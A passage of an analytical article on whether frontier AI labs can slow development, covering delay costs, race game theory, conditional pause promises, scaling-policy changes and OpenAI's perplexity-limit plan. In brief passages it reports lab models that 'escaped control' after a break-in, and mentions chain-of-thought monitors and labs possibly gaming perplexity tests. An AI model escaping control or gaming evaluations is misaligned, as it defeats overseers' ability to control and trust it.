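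Yet Anthropic's shares rose by as much as about 11% on the day it announced its delay, according to Fraza. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the announcement. Investors may also have doubted that much would change. *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, which the asset manager Invesco wrote after Amodei's September essay, says that a real slowdown would threaten the growth in demand for compute, but is sceptical that the labs are serious. If other investors share that doubt, they have yet to react to a slowdown they believe is real.

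Rodriguez lists the best researchers among the things a lab can lose to rivals each week it holds back. People who want to work on the most capable models have a reason to join the lab that is moving fastest. But Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, so slowing down could also help a lab hire. The staff Anthropic has reassigned are a more definite loss to capabilities research. An RL specialist who now works on security is not improving the next model, and won't be in January either unless they move back.

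Compute is the largest expense. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and most of the contracts cannot be cancelled, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. It owes $252 billion of that to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". If the payments were spread evenly, six weeks of payments would total between $5 billion and $7 billion. Anthropic would waste that much only if every chip sat idle, but it can use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments. It also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so the cost of unused chips would not force it to cut short a six-week delay.

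### Six weeks out of a two-month lead

The loss of a lead is harder to express in dollars, but a simple calculation gives its rough size. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Suppose that a lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival on this measure, and that it makes no progress for six weeks while the rival continues at the usual rate. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so the length of task that the rival's AI can complete grows by a factor of

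2^(1.38 / 3.6) ≈ 1.30

which is an improvement of about 30%. At the start, the leader's AI could complete tasks 47% longer than the rival's could, because 2^(2 / 3.6) is about 1.47. After six weeks that advantage is down to 13%. In terms of time, the leader has spent 42 days of a 61-day lead and has 19 left, or a little under three weeks.

What a lab gives up depends heavily on the size of its lead. A lab one month ahead of a rival would end the stop almost two weeks behind. Against a Chinese lab six to nine months behind, the same stop would use up between 15% and 23% of the lead. A lab can therefore be quite safe from Chinese competition and still fear losing its place to another American company.

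A lab that uses up its lead now will also not have it later, when it may need it more. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then. If that is right, a six-week stop today could use up all the time the company is counting on. Such a short lead would also be a reason to doubt the plan, since a month is very little time to solve a hard research problem.

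A lab now gives up more progress with each week of delay than it used to. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. At double the old rate, a lab that stops completely for six weeks gives up as much progress as it would once have made in twelve.

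### Why the delay need not cost six weeks

Anthropic has not stopped completely, so the calculation above overstates its loss. While pretraining is delayed, the company can look for better training methods and use them in the January run, which may then produce a better model than a November run would have. Adopting these methods is somewhat slower now, because before Anthropic uses major algorithmic advances in training, it assesses whether they are safe and whether it can still monitor the resulting models.

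Modelling by the AI Futures Project, an outside group that forecasts AI development, suggests that Anthropic's two measures will have a tiny effect on overall progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

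The two-week wait has more effect than the six-week delay because the delay postpones the pretraining run once, while the wait applies to every model that advances the frontier. Each time, the wait keeps the company's best new research tool out of capabilities work when that tool would give the largest boost.

Häggström uses simpler arithmetic and gets a longer total delay. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point when Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each adds up to 84 days, which he thinks is absurdly little given the danger. He acknowledges that this assumes no progress during the waits. Staff would keep working with the previous model, so the true delay is probably shorter, which strengthens his complaint.

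Lifland's two to three days is the delay in AI reaching a certain level, not the delay in Anthropic's next product going on sale. If the company needs the new pretraining run for a particular model, customers may wait most of the six weeks for it. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover only some of the time, and he could be right about that model even if Lifland is right about AI progress as a whole. Anthropic could therefore fall several weeks behind commercially but only a few days behind in research.

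### What a compute cap would change

A lab that wanted to slow itself further could cap its own compute. Neither Anthropic's delay nor OpenAI's pauses set any limit on the total compute the company may spend on making its models more capable. A lab that postpones a training run can still make the run as large as planned, and it can use the chips for other research while it waits.

A cap on all capabilities research would rule out both options. It would cover pretraining, RL, experiments and the compute used by AI systems working as researchers. A lab running a million copies of a model to look for better training methods would have to run fewer. The cap would also last as long as the lab kept it, whereas Anthropic can return to full speed in January. Lifland prefers caps of this kind to the capability thresholds that Amodei favours.

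A cap on pretraining alone would be much easier to get around. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the major companies were already turning to other ways of improving their models, such as having them reason longer before answering. A lab that capped only its pretraining could move the spare compute into those methods and keep advancing.

Even a broad cap might set a lab back less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about American labs as a group: each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses a smaller share of its progress. If each step took ten times as much compute as the last, a lab that halved its compute would fall back by less than a third of a step. It could also use the spare chips to serve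 customers, and the extra revenue would offset part of the loss. The same arithmetic means a modest cap would not slow a lab much.

A fixed cap on compute becomes looser as algorithms improve. If a year of improvements halved the compute needed for a given result, a lab at its cap could do what would have taken twice the cap a year earlier. To keep the limit equally tight, the lab would have to halve its cap over that year, while its rivals had the better algorithms and probably more chips.

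How quickly this happens depends partly on what the cap covers. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap on all capabilities research would slow the lab's own discoveries, while a cap on individual training runs would leave its researchers free to look for ways around the limit. Under either cap, the lab could still adopt methods its rivals publish. A lab that capped only itself would therefore keep improving, but would probably fall behind competitors that had the same methods and no cap.

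## Whether one lab's slowdown makes others slow down

When a lab slows down alone, the effect on the world depends mostly on its rivals. If they continue at full speed, one of them will soon have the most advanced model, but if they slow down too, even partly, the lab may gain much more time than it gives up.

### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that one lab could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than several labs pausing together. A lone pause would change which lab leads, but wouldn't start the wider deliberation the company thought was missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

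If the leading lab pauses, a rival overtakes it only if the pause lasts longer than its lead. If the leader stops for good, the frontier doesn't advance until the nearest rival catches up, and then it advances at the rival's speed. The leader can therefore delay the frontier by about the length of its lead, even if no other lab slows down. A second-place lab can't delay the frontier by pausing, though it may make the leader feel less hurried.

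Anthropic also assumes in its warning that whoever catches up will be less careful. The company has an interest in this assumption, which gives any lab that considers itself responsible a reason to stay ahead. The nearest rival may not be the least cautious one. Anthropic's nearest rival is probably OpenAI, which has paused over safety, though a year-long pause could let Chinese labs catch up too.

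The prediction that no wider process would follow looks weaker. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Anthropic was voluntarily withholding Mythos at the time, but the model's abilities probably alarmed officials more than the company's restraint did. A lab that paused without showing such abilities might therefore get less of a reaction.

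### Irving's reply

Geoffrey Irving, co-founder of the alignment research organisation Resolution, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, partly because he thinks that if one lab stopped, others would follow. In the comment that thezvi quoted in August, he wrote that one lab's stop would make stopping "more peer-compatible" for others. Presumably he means that people at other labs could then propose a stop without seeming naive.

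Irving had been more hesitant earlier in the summer. On 29 June, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Tom Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and asked whether any one actor should slow down unilaterally. Irving replied, "I think that's hard," and pointed instead to the small number of people who would have to agree, probably fewer than ten worldwide. He already wanted AI to slow down immediately, so the break-in may have changed his mind only about acting alone.

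In his comment, he claims that the danger is now great enough for a lab to stop even if its rivals don't, and that if one lab stopped, others would too. A simple model shows that either claim could be true without the other.

### Two labs competing for one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 10. They split it if both race or if both stop, and if only one races, it takes everything. A catastrophe costs each lab 100, whoever causes it. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if both stop, r1 if one races and r2 if both race. On average, the labs can then expect:

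- 5 each if both stop
- 10 − 100 × r1 for a lab that races alone, and −100 × r1 for the lab that stopped
- 5 − 100 × r2 each if both race

If its rival has stopped, a lab gains by racing only when 10 − 100 × r1 is more than 5, that is, when r1 is below 5%. If its rival is racing, the lab gains by racing only when 5 − 100 × r2 is more than −100 × r1, that is, when r2 − r1 is below 5%.

| r1 and r2 | Both stop | Racing alone | Stopping alone | Both race | A lab's best choice |
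|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 5 | 8 | −2 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 6% and 9% | 5 | 4 | −6 | −4 | Do the same as the rival |
| 6% and 15% | 5 | 4 | −6 | −10 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

At 2% and 4%, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get 1 each, though each would get 5 if both stopped. If only one stops, it gets −2 and its rival gets 8, so Anthropic's argument holds.

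At 6% and 9%, the labs are in an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does. If both are racing and one stops, publicly and for good, the other can get 4 by racing or 5 by stopping. It therefore stops too, and both labs go from −4 to 5. This fits Irving's claim that stopping spreads. He also makes the stronger claim that a lab should stop even if it is certain that its rival will carry on, which is true at 6% and 15%.

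When its rival is racing anyway, a lab should consider how much danger it adds, which may be much less than the total. If each lab had an independent 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 11.6%, and the second lab would add 5.6 percentage points, just enough to make stopping worthwhile. The total could be as low as 9% if the labs' dangers overlap, perhaps because both would make the same mistake, or as high as 15% if the labs become more careless under pressure from each other.

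The model also has a less encouraging case, at 3% and 10%, in which a lab should stop if its rival races but race if its rival stops. This game is known as chicken. If one lab stops, the other has a reason to keep racing, because racing alone is worth 7 and stopping too is worth only 5.

Trust matters most in the assurance game. If the labs have to choose at the same time, each must guess what the other will do. Suppose a lab thinks its rival will stop with probability q. At 6% and 9%, stopping is worth 5q − 6(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 4q − 4(1 − q). Stopping is better only if q is above two-thirds. Two labs that would both like to stop may go on racing because neither is confident enough that the other will stop.

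### Which game are the labs playing?

Some lab leaders talk as if they were in an assurance game, where each would prefer to pause if the others did, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather continue while the others paused. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. But an executive who doesn't expect competitors to pause can say this without expecting to have to pause himself.

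Anthropic's June essay has elements of both games. The company expected to slow down or pause if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it also wrote that the incentive to defect quietly was "enormous", because a lab that continued while others paused could take the lead. Both can be true if labs disagree about the danger. A lab that puts r1 at 6% wants to stop alongside its rival. If the rival puts r1 at 4%, it expects a payoff of 6 from racing alone and 5 from stopping, so it will keep racing during the pause. Whether one lab's stop leads its rival to stop therefore depends on how large the rival thinks the risk is, and the first lab may know little about that.

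The 5% limit is half the prize divided by the loss each lab would suffer in a catastrophe. If that loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would be 0.5%. A company that also counted the harm to everyone else would have a much lower limit than one that counted only its own losses.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model in which neither side gains anything from a joint pause on building superintelligence. If winning brings a benefit W and a catastrophe does harm D, building alone is worse than a joint pause when the probability of catastrophe is above W / (W + D). This threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side would want to break an agreement that it trusted the other to keep.

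This is a better argument for an agreement than for stopping alone. The post assumes that the danger is the same whether one side builds or both do, so a side that stops alone loses the prize without making anyone safer. If its rival is sure to build, it should build too. Replying to a comment, the post's author says that stopping can become the best choice whatever the other side does if the losing side's AI could also cause a catastrophe, which resembles the 6% and 15% case.

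All these calculations assume that the labs are equally strong, choose only once and can't slow down partially. They also assume that a lab learns nothing about safety in the time it gains by stopping, and that its existing models pose no danger. Real labs can watch each other and change course, which greatly affects whether a slowdown spreads.

### Formal models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the best-known formal model of an AI race, leaves this out too. In the model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. The first team to finish wins, and the care it took determines the chance of avoiding disaster. More teams or greater enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But each team chooses only once, so the others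 can't respond if one takes more care, and that team just becomes less likely to win.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) identifies conditions that favor cooperation and closely fit the two-lab game, although it has no formal model. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when they gain more from mutual cooperation, and when they lose more if nobody cooperates. They are also more likely to cooperate if they lose little by cooperating alone and gain little by exploiting another's cooperation. An outsider who wanted a slowdown to spread could work on any of these conditions, for example by insuring the first lab to stop against part of its losses, which would make stopping alone less risky.

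In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other. Each firm develops a technology until it decides to stop, and it can't restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

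If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of disaster from a little more development equals the percentage by which it would raise a firm's profits. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3% but carry a 4% risk of ending them. If its rival has already stopped, the firm should stop too. The rival knows this, so it can safely stop first. In these conditions, a unilateral stop works without either side making a promise.

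If news that one firm has stopped travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, because the first to stop loses too much ground before the other finds out. With faster news they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. Firms may also suspect that a rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone) ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster news can even make things worse for a while at this level of trust, because it makes it more attractive to wait for the other firm to stop first.

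Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June essay, summarised these results in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He concluded that slowing down will require ways for companies to share information about their AI development and tools for verifying it. That follows from the paper, but the paper also implies that a lab has a reason to stop first if its rivals can see that it has stopped and are afraid enough of the technology.

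Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can speed up and slow down whenever they like. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and danger appears when the most advanced firm gets ahead of it. They compare two possible equilibria, racing and pacing, and the results fall into three ranges, much like the rows of the table above. Only racing is an equilibrium if the danger is low, both are if it is moderate, and only pacing is if it is high.

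The boundaries between these ranges depend on how much profit growth a firm gives up by pacing. It gives up less if its rival also paces, because the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss, and more if its rival races. Pacing together becomes possible when the danger outweighs the smaller loss, and racing stops being an equilibrium when the danger outweighs the larger one. In an example with moderate danger, a leader slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both firms stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed. One leader may therefore slow while another races only because they expect different responses from the follower.

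The same paper shows that because labs use new models internally before releasing them, a firm that secretly stops pacing can build up a lead before anyone notices. If its models stay hidden for two months and safety advances at half the speed of an all-out race, the firm gains a lead equal to one month of racing. The economists suggest that outside evaluators of the kind Amodei wants could shorten the time before others notice.

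In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the effect of one lab's restraint. Gan models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much of their compute goes into research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%.

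If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down partially and the industry gets part of the benefit, because the other labs still want to arrive first and each bears only a share of the danger it creates. Gan adds that rivals may not slow down at all, depending on how the prize works. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is. The model does suggest that a lone slowdown could have some effect on rivals but still fall far short of a rule that binds them all.

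### Example, recruitment and pressure

Anthropic calls its theory of how good behaviour spreads a "race to the top". As thezvi explains it, the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible, then use something like market forces to make other companies adopt them. Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

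This is a chief executive's account of his own success. thezvi points out that the signal is flawed, because people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture and may exaggerate how much its safety practices influenced them. He also objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place. This objection is especially relevant to slowing down, because a lab can copy a testing procedure and still try to win, but would have to give up some progress to copy a long pause.

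Recruitment could still make racing less attractive. In the 2% and 4% case, a penalty of more than 3 on any lab that races would make stopping the best choice whatever its rival did. The penalty might be lost recruits, lost customers or political trouble. But it would have to equal nearly a third of the whole prize, and customers and staff would have to impose it on every lab that raced.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. Amodei's approach, by contrast, rewards the more careful lab with better recruits. If the people most worried about AI all left, the labs that employ the most of them would lose the most. For example, if everyone who signed the July letter on pacing left, the share of staff Anthropic lost would be more than three times OpenAI's.

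Their departure could also leave fewer people inside the labs to argue for slowing down. But those who left could speak more freely, and governments and independent evaluators need their skills. Irving made a more limited case in June. He thought many safety researchers should move to governments or non-profits because the labs already had so many that one more added little, but that it would probably be bad if all of them left at once.

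A lab that has slowed also has a commercial reason to want its rivals slowed. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July break-in, and Altman then told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, according to Axios. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. Altman described the break-in as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", so fear as well as commercial interest may explain his lobbying. Whatever his motive, one company's slowdown can lead to government pressure on the others, even if no rival wants to imitate it.

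Information about danger may spread between labs more easily than restraint does. It can change a rival's estimate of the risk, and therefore what the rival thinks it would gain or lose by slowing down. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own systems and reported that their models had escaped control in similar ways, according to a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders quoted by thezvi. A lab that paused without explaining why would give its rivals much less reason to check their own systems.

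### Giving the best model to everyone else

Jeremy Howard proposed barring the leading lab from using its top model for frontier research while letting everyone else use it. This would reverse the usual effect of a lead. Howard (2026) argued that it would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

If only one lab adopts the rule, its rivals can use its best model for research and catch up sooner, and they have no duty to stop using their own best models for research once they lead. If every lab follows the rule, a lab that moves ahead must stop using its new best model for research, while the lab it overtook can use that model to catch up. The frontier still advances, but a lead does less to help a lab get further ahead, so labs have less reason to hurry.

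Gan's model supports part of this idea. In it, if every lab immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But Howard would share only access to the finished AI model, not the methods for building it. A lab could still profit from keeping those methods secret, and competitors in other countries would also get access to the model.

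### What rivals did when a lab held back

The customers, researchers and chips that a lab gives up may go to its competitors, which can spend the extra revenue on more compute. If a lab cut its capabilities research by 100 units and its competitors used those resources to add 40, the industry's total would fall by only 60.

Little of this could happen during Anthropic's recent delay, because the company kept its staff and compute and continued to sell its products. The delay was mild for the same reasons.

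Anthropic's earlier decisions to hold back models are more discouraging. Anthropic says it trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world, and Anthropic released Claude the following year. By Amodei's account, Anthropic probably also lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos in 2026. Its restraint doesn't seem to have slowed its rivals in either case. They may not have been deliberately exploiting it, since they would have kept working on their own models anyway.

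OpenAI's pauses had no obvious immediate effect on other labs either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September halt, but it must have been preparing the release for some time, so the date is weak evidence of how Anthropic reacted. Even Musk, who endorsed pacing, predicted that research was unlikely to slow.

Anthropic also delayed a training run later in the autumn. It had more reason to do so after the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI's pauses may have made the decision easier. But Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard for Anthropic's next models, and the similarity between the two labs' decisions is not enough to show that one caused the other.

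These slowdowns were also poor tests of whether one lab's stop can lead others to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, rivals respond to a stop that they can see and that the firm can't undo. OpenAI gave no dates for its slowdown, and Anthropic plans to end its delay in January. A rival that expects a lab to return to full speed within weeks has little reason to give up its own plans.

In the clearest recent case of copying, OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators on the same day Anthropic did. Although this commitment would barely slow OpenAI's research, thezvi was reporting by the end of November that the labs were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

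## Promises to slow if rivals do, and agreements between labs

A lab that fears losing its lead can promise to slow down only if its rivals do. The promise assures rivals that they would not be slowing alone, but the lab risks little by making it if they are likely to refuse, so the terms matter a great deal.

### What a credible promise needs

Rivals can rely on a lab's conditional promise only if it specifies what event triggers the slowdown, how to check whether the other labs have complied, when the lab can return to full speed, and who settles disputes. Without a specified trigger, the lab can always say it doesn't have to slow yet. If nobody can check compliance, it can accuse its rivals of cheating and continue at full speed. Some labs would accept a three-month pause but refuse one with no stated end. A lab that settles disputes about its own promise will usually decide in its own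 favour.

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and that each lab must be able to confirm that the others have stopped. Anthropic's own promise, a few lines earlier, omits most of these details. The company wrote that if systems for checking a slowdown existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

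Anthropic's promise to slow depends on what rivals do, however dangerous the models become. Anthropic did not say how much rivals would have to slow, or which of them count as near the frontier. It wrote that a meaningful pause needs labs in several countries, so Chinese developers six to nine months behind probably count. If one of them refused, that could release Anthropic from its promise. Checking compliance depended on systems that nobody had built, though Anthropic said it would help develop them. Amodei later called embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. The June statement does not set a release condition or name anyone to act as judge.

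"We expect that we would" is also a forecast, which a company can revise without breaking its word. Anthropic was even more guarded with investors. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Even sincere promises of this kind can deadlock. If Anthropic promises to slow once OpenAI has slowed, and OpenAI promises the reverse, both can keep racing without breaking their word. A common start date solves this because nobody has to go first. Five labs could each sign an agreement to slow down on 1 March if all five have signed by 1 February. But any one of them could block the agreement by refusing to sign. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force because all 44 states named in it must ratify it,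 and some have not. Requiring only three of the five labs to sign would make a start more likely, but those three would then be slowing while two competitors raced.

### How safety policies came to mention rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause when its safeguards fell behind. That version already let the company loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe.

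The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would publicly admit how high the risk had become and press the US government to regulate.

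*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026. The old policy required certain safeguards at each level of capability, while the new one lets the company respond more flexibly. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

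So when Senator Sanders reminded Anthropic in August 2026 of its promise to pause, the company had withdrawn it six months earlier.

Time reported in February that Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic has also clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require a pause.

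Limiting the promise to times when Anthropic leads makes some sense, because only the leader can slow the frontier by stopping. But labs keep their newest models to themselves, so Anthropic may not know whether it leads. Anthropic also makes that judgment itself, and if it would rather not delay, it has a reason to conclude that another lab is ahead.

People dispute how firm the original promise was. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. The post concedes that it was easy to get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, concludes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but considers it better to withdraw them openly than to break them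 quietly later. A promise that its maker can rewrite at any time gives weak assurance to rivals who would have to slow down in reliance on it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about competitors. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some measures for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

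Under these clauses, each lab reserves the right to relax its safeguards if others relax theirs, which reverses the promise to slow if others slow. One lab's reasoning may be sound, because a second unsafe model can add little danger when a similar one is already on sale. But if all the labs reason this way, the least careful of them sets the standard for everyone. Anthropic gave this outcome as its reason for dropping the pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

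### OpenAI's plan for common limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a plan for shared limits by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a lab should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

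The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. This goes further than most safety policies, which let a lab build anything it can make safe. NDTV Profit reports that Altman himself called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not been trained on and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the token that really came next a probability of p₁ at the first step, p₂ at the second and so on, then over N tokens

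log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that gave 50% to one correct token and 12.5% to the next would have a perplexity of 4, which means it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Lower is better.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability its models assign to the correct token has risen from 37% to more than 45%. Those are small changes for such a large difference in ability. Pachocki writes that OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76.

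Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki sees this as a reason to set limits on the score, because labs can test only for dangers they have thought of, while a limit on perplexity would also make them stop before unforeseen abilities appeared. He expects more transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, and proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

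Perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute cap: it reflects improvements in pretraining methods, whereas a compute cap loosens as algorithms improve. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

Comparing labs is harder. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which outsiders do not have. Microsoft, which has access to the data and uses the same tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Most labs use different tokenizers. If one lab's tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and another's cuts it into 200, models that predict the whole passage equally well might score 0.80 and 1.00 respectively, a gap nearly as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models. Mustafa Suleyman,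 Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens. The labs would still need a common set of text that none of them had trained on.

A worse problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity score. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. A perplexity limit would have missed that progress, and today it would leave labs the same loophole as a cap on pretraining compute.

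Pachocki also admits that a lower score doesn't correspond to success at any particular task. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, but no one knows where it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would get looser when they mattered most. A binding limit would also give labs a new reason to cheat. They now compete to show low scores, but a lab close to a limit would want a high one and could look for test data that made its model seem weaker.

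OpenAI also has not explained how perplexity would serve its principle about people. A perplexity score doesn't show how far a model exceeds a human at research or persuasion, so somebody would have to decide what score makes a model too smart.

The plan outlines a trigger and a release condition, with labs stopping at a certain score and resuming once monitoring had improved enough. But Pachocki proposed no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will take judgment but doesn't say whose, and it names nobody to enforce them. Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman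 and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

The labs do not currently publish the same numbers. According to thezvi, Anthropic prefers capability tests and has not released its perplexity scores, though he thinks securities law may make releasing them difficult until the company's post-listing quiet period ends on 14 December.

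### Why an agreement could be illegal

If the labs agreed on a limit, their lawyers might tell them not to sign. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", including price-fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output. Once a court has put an agreement in that category, it will not consider the reasons for it.

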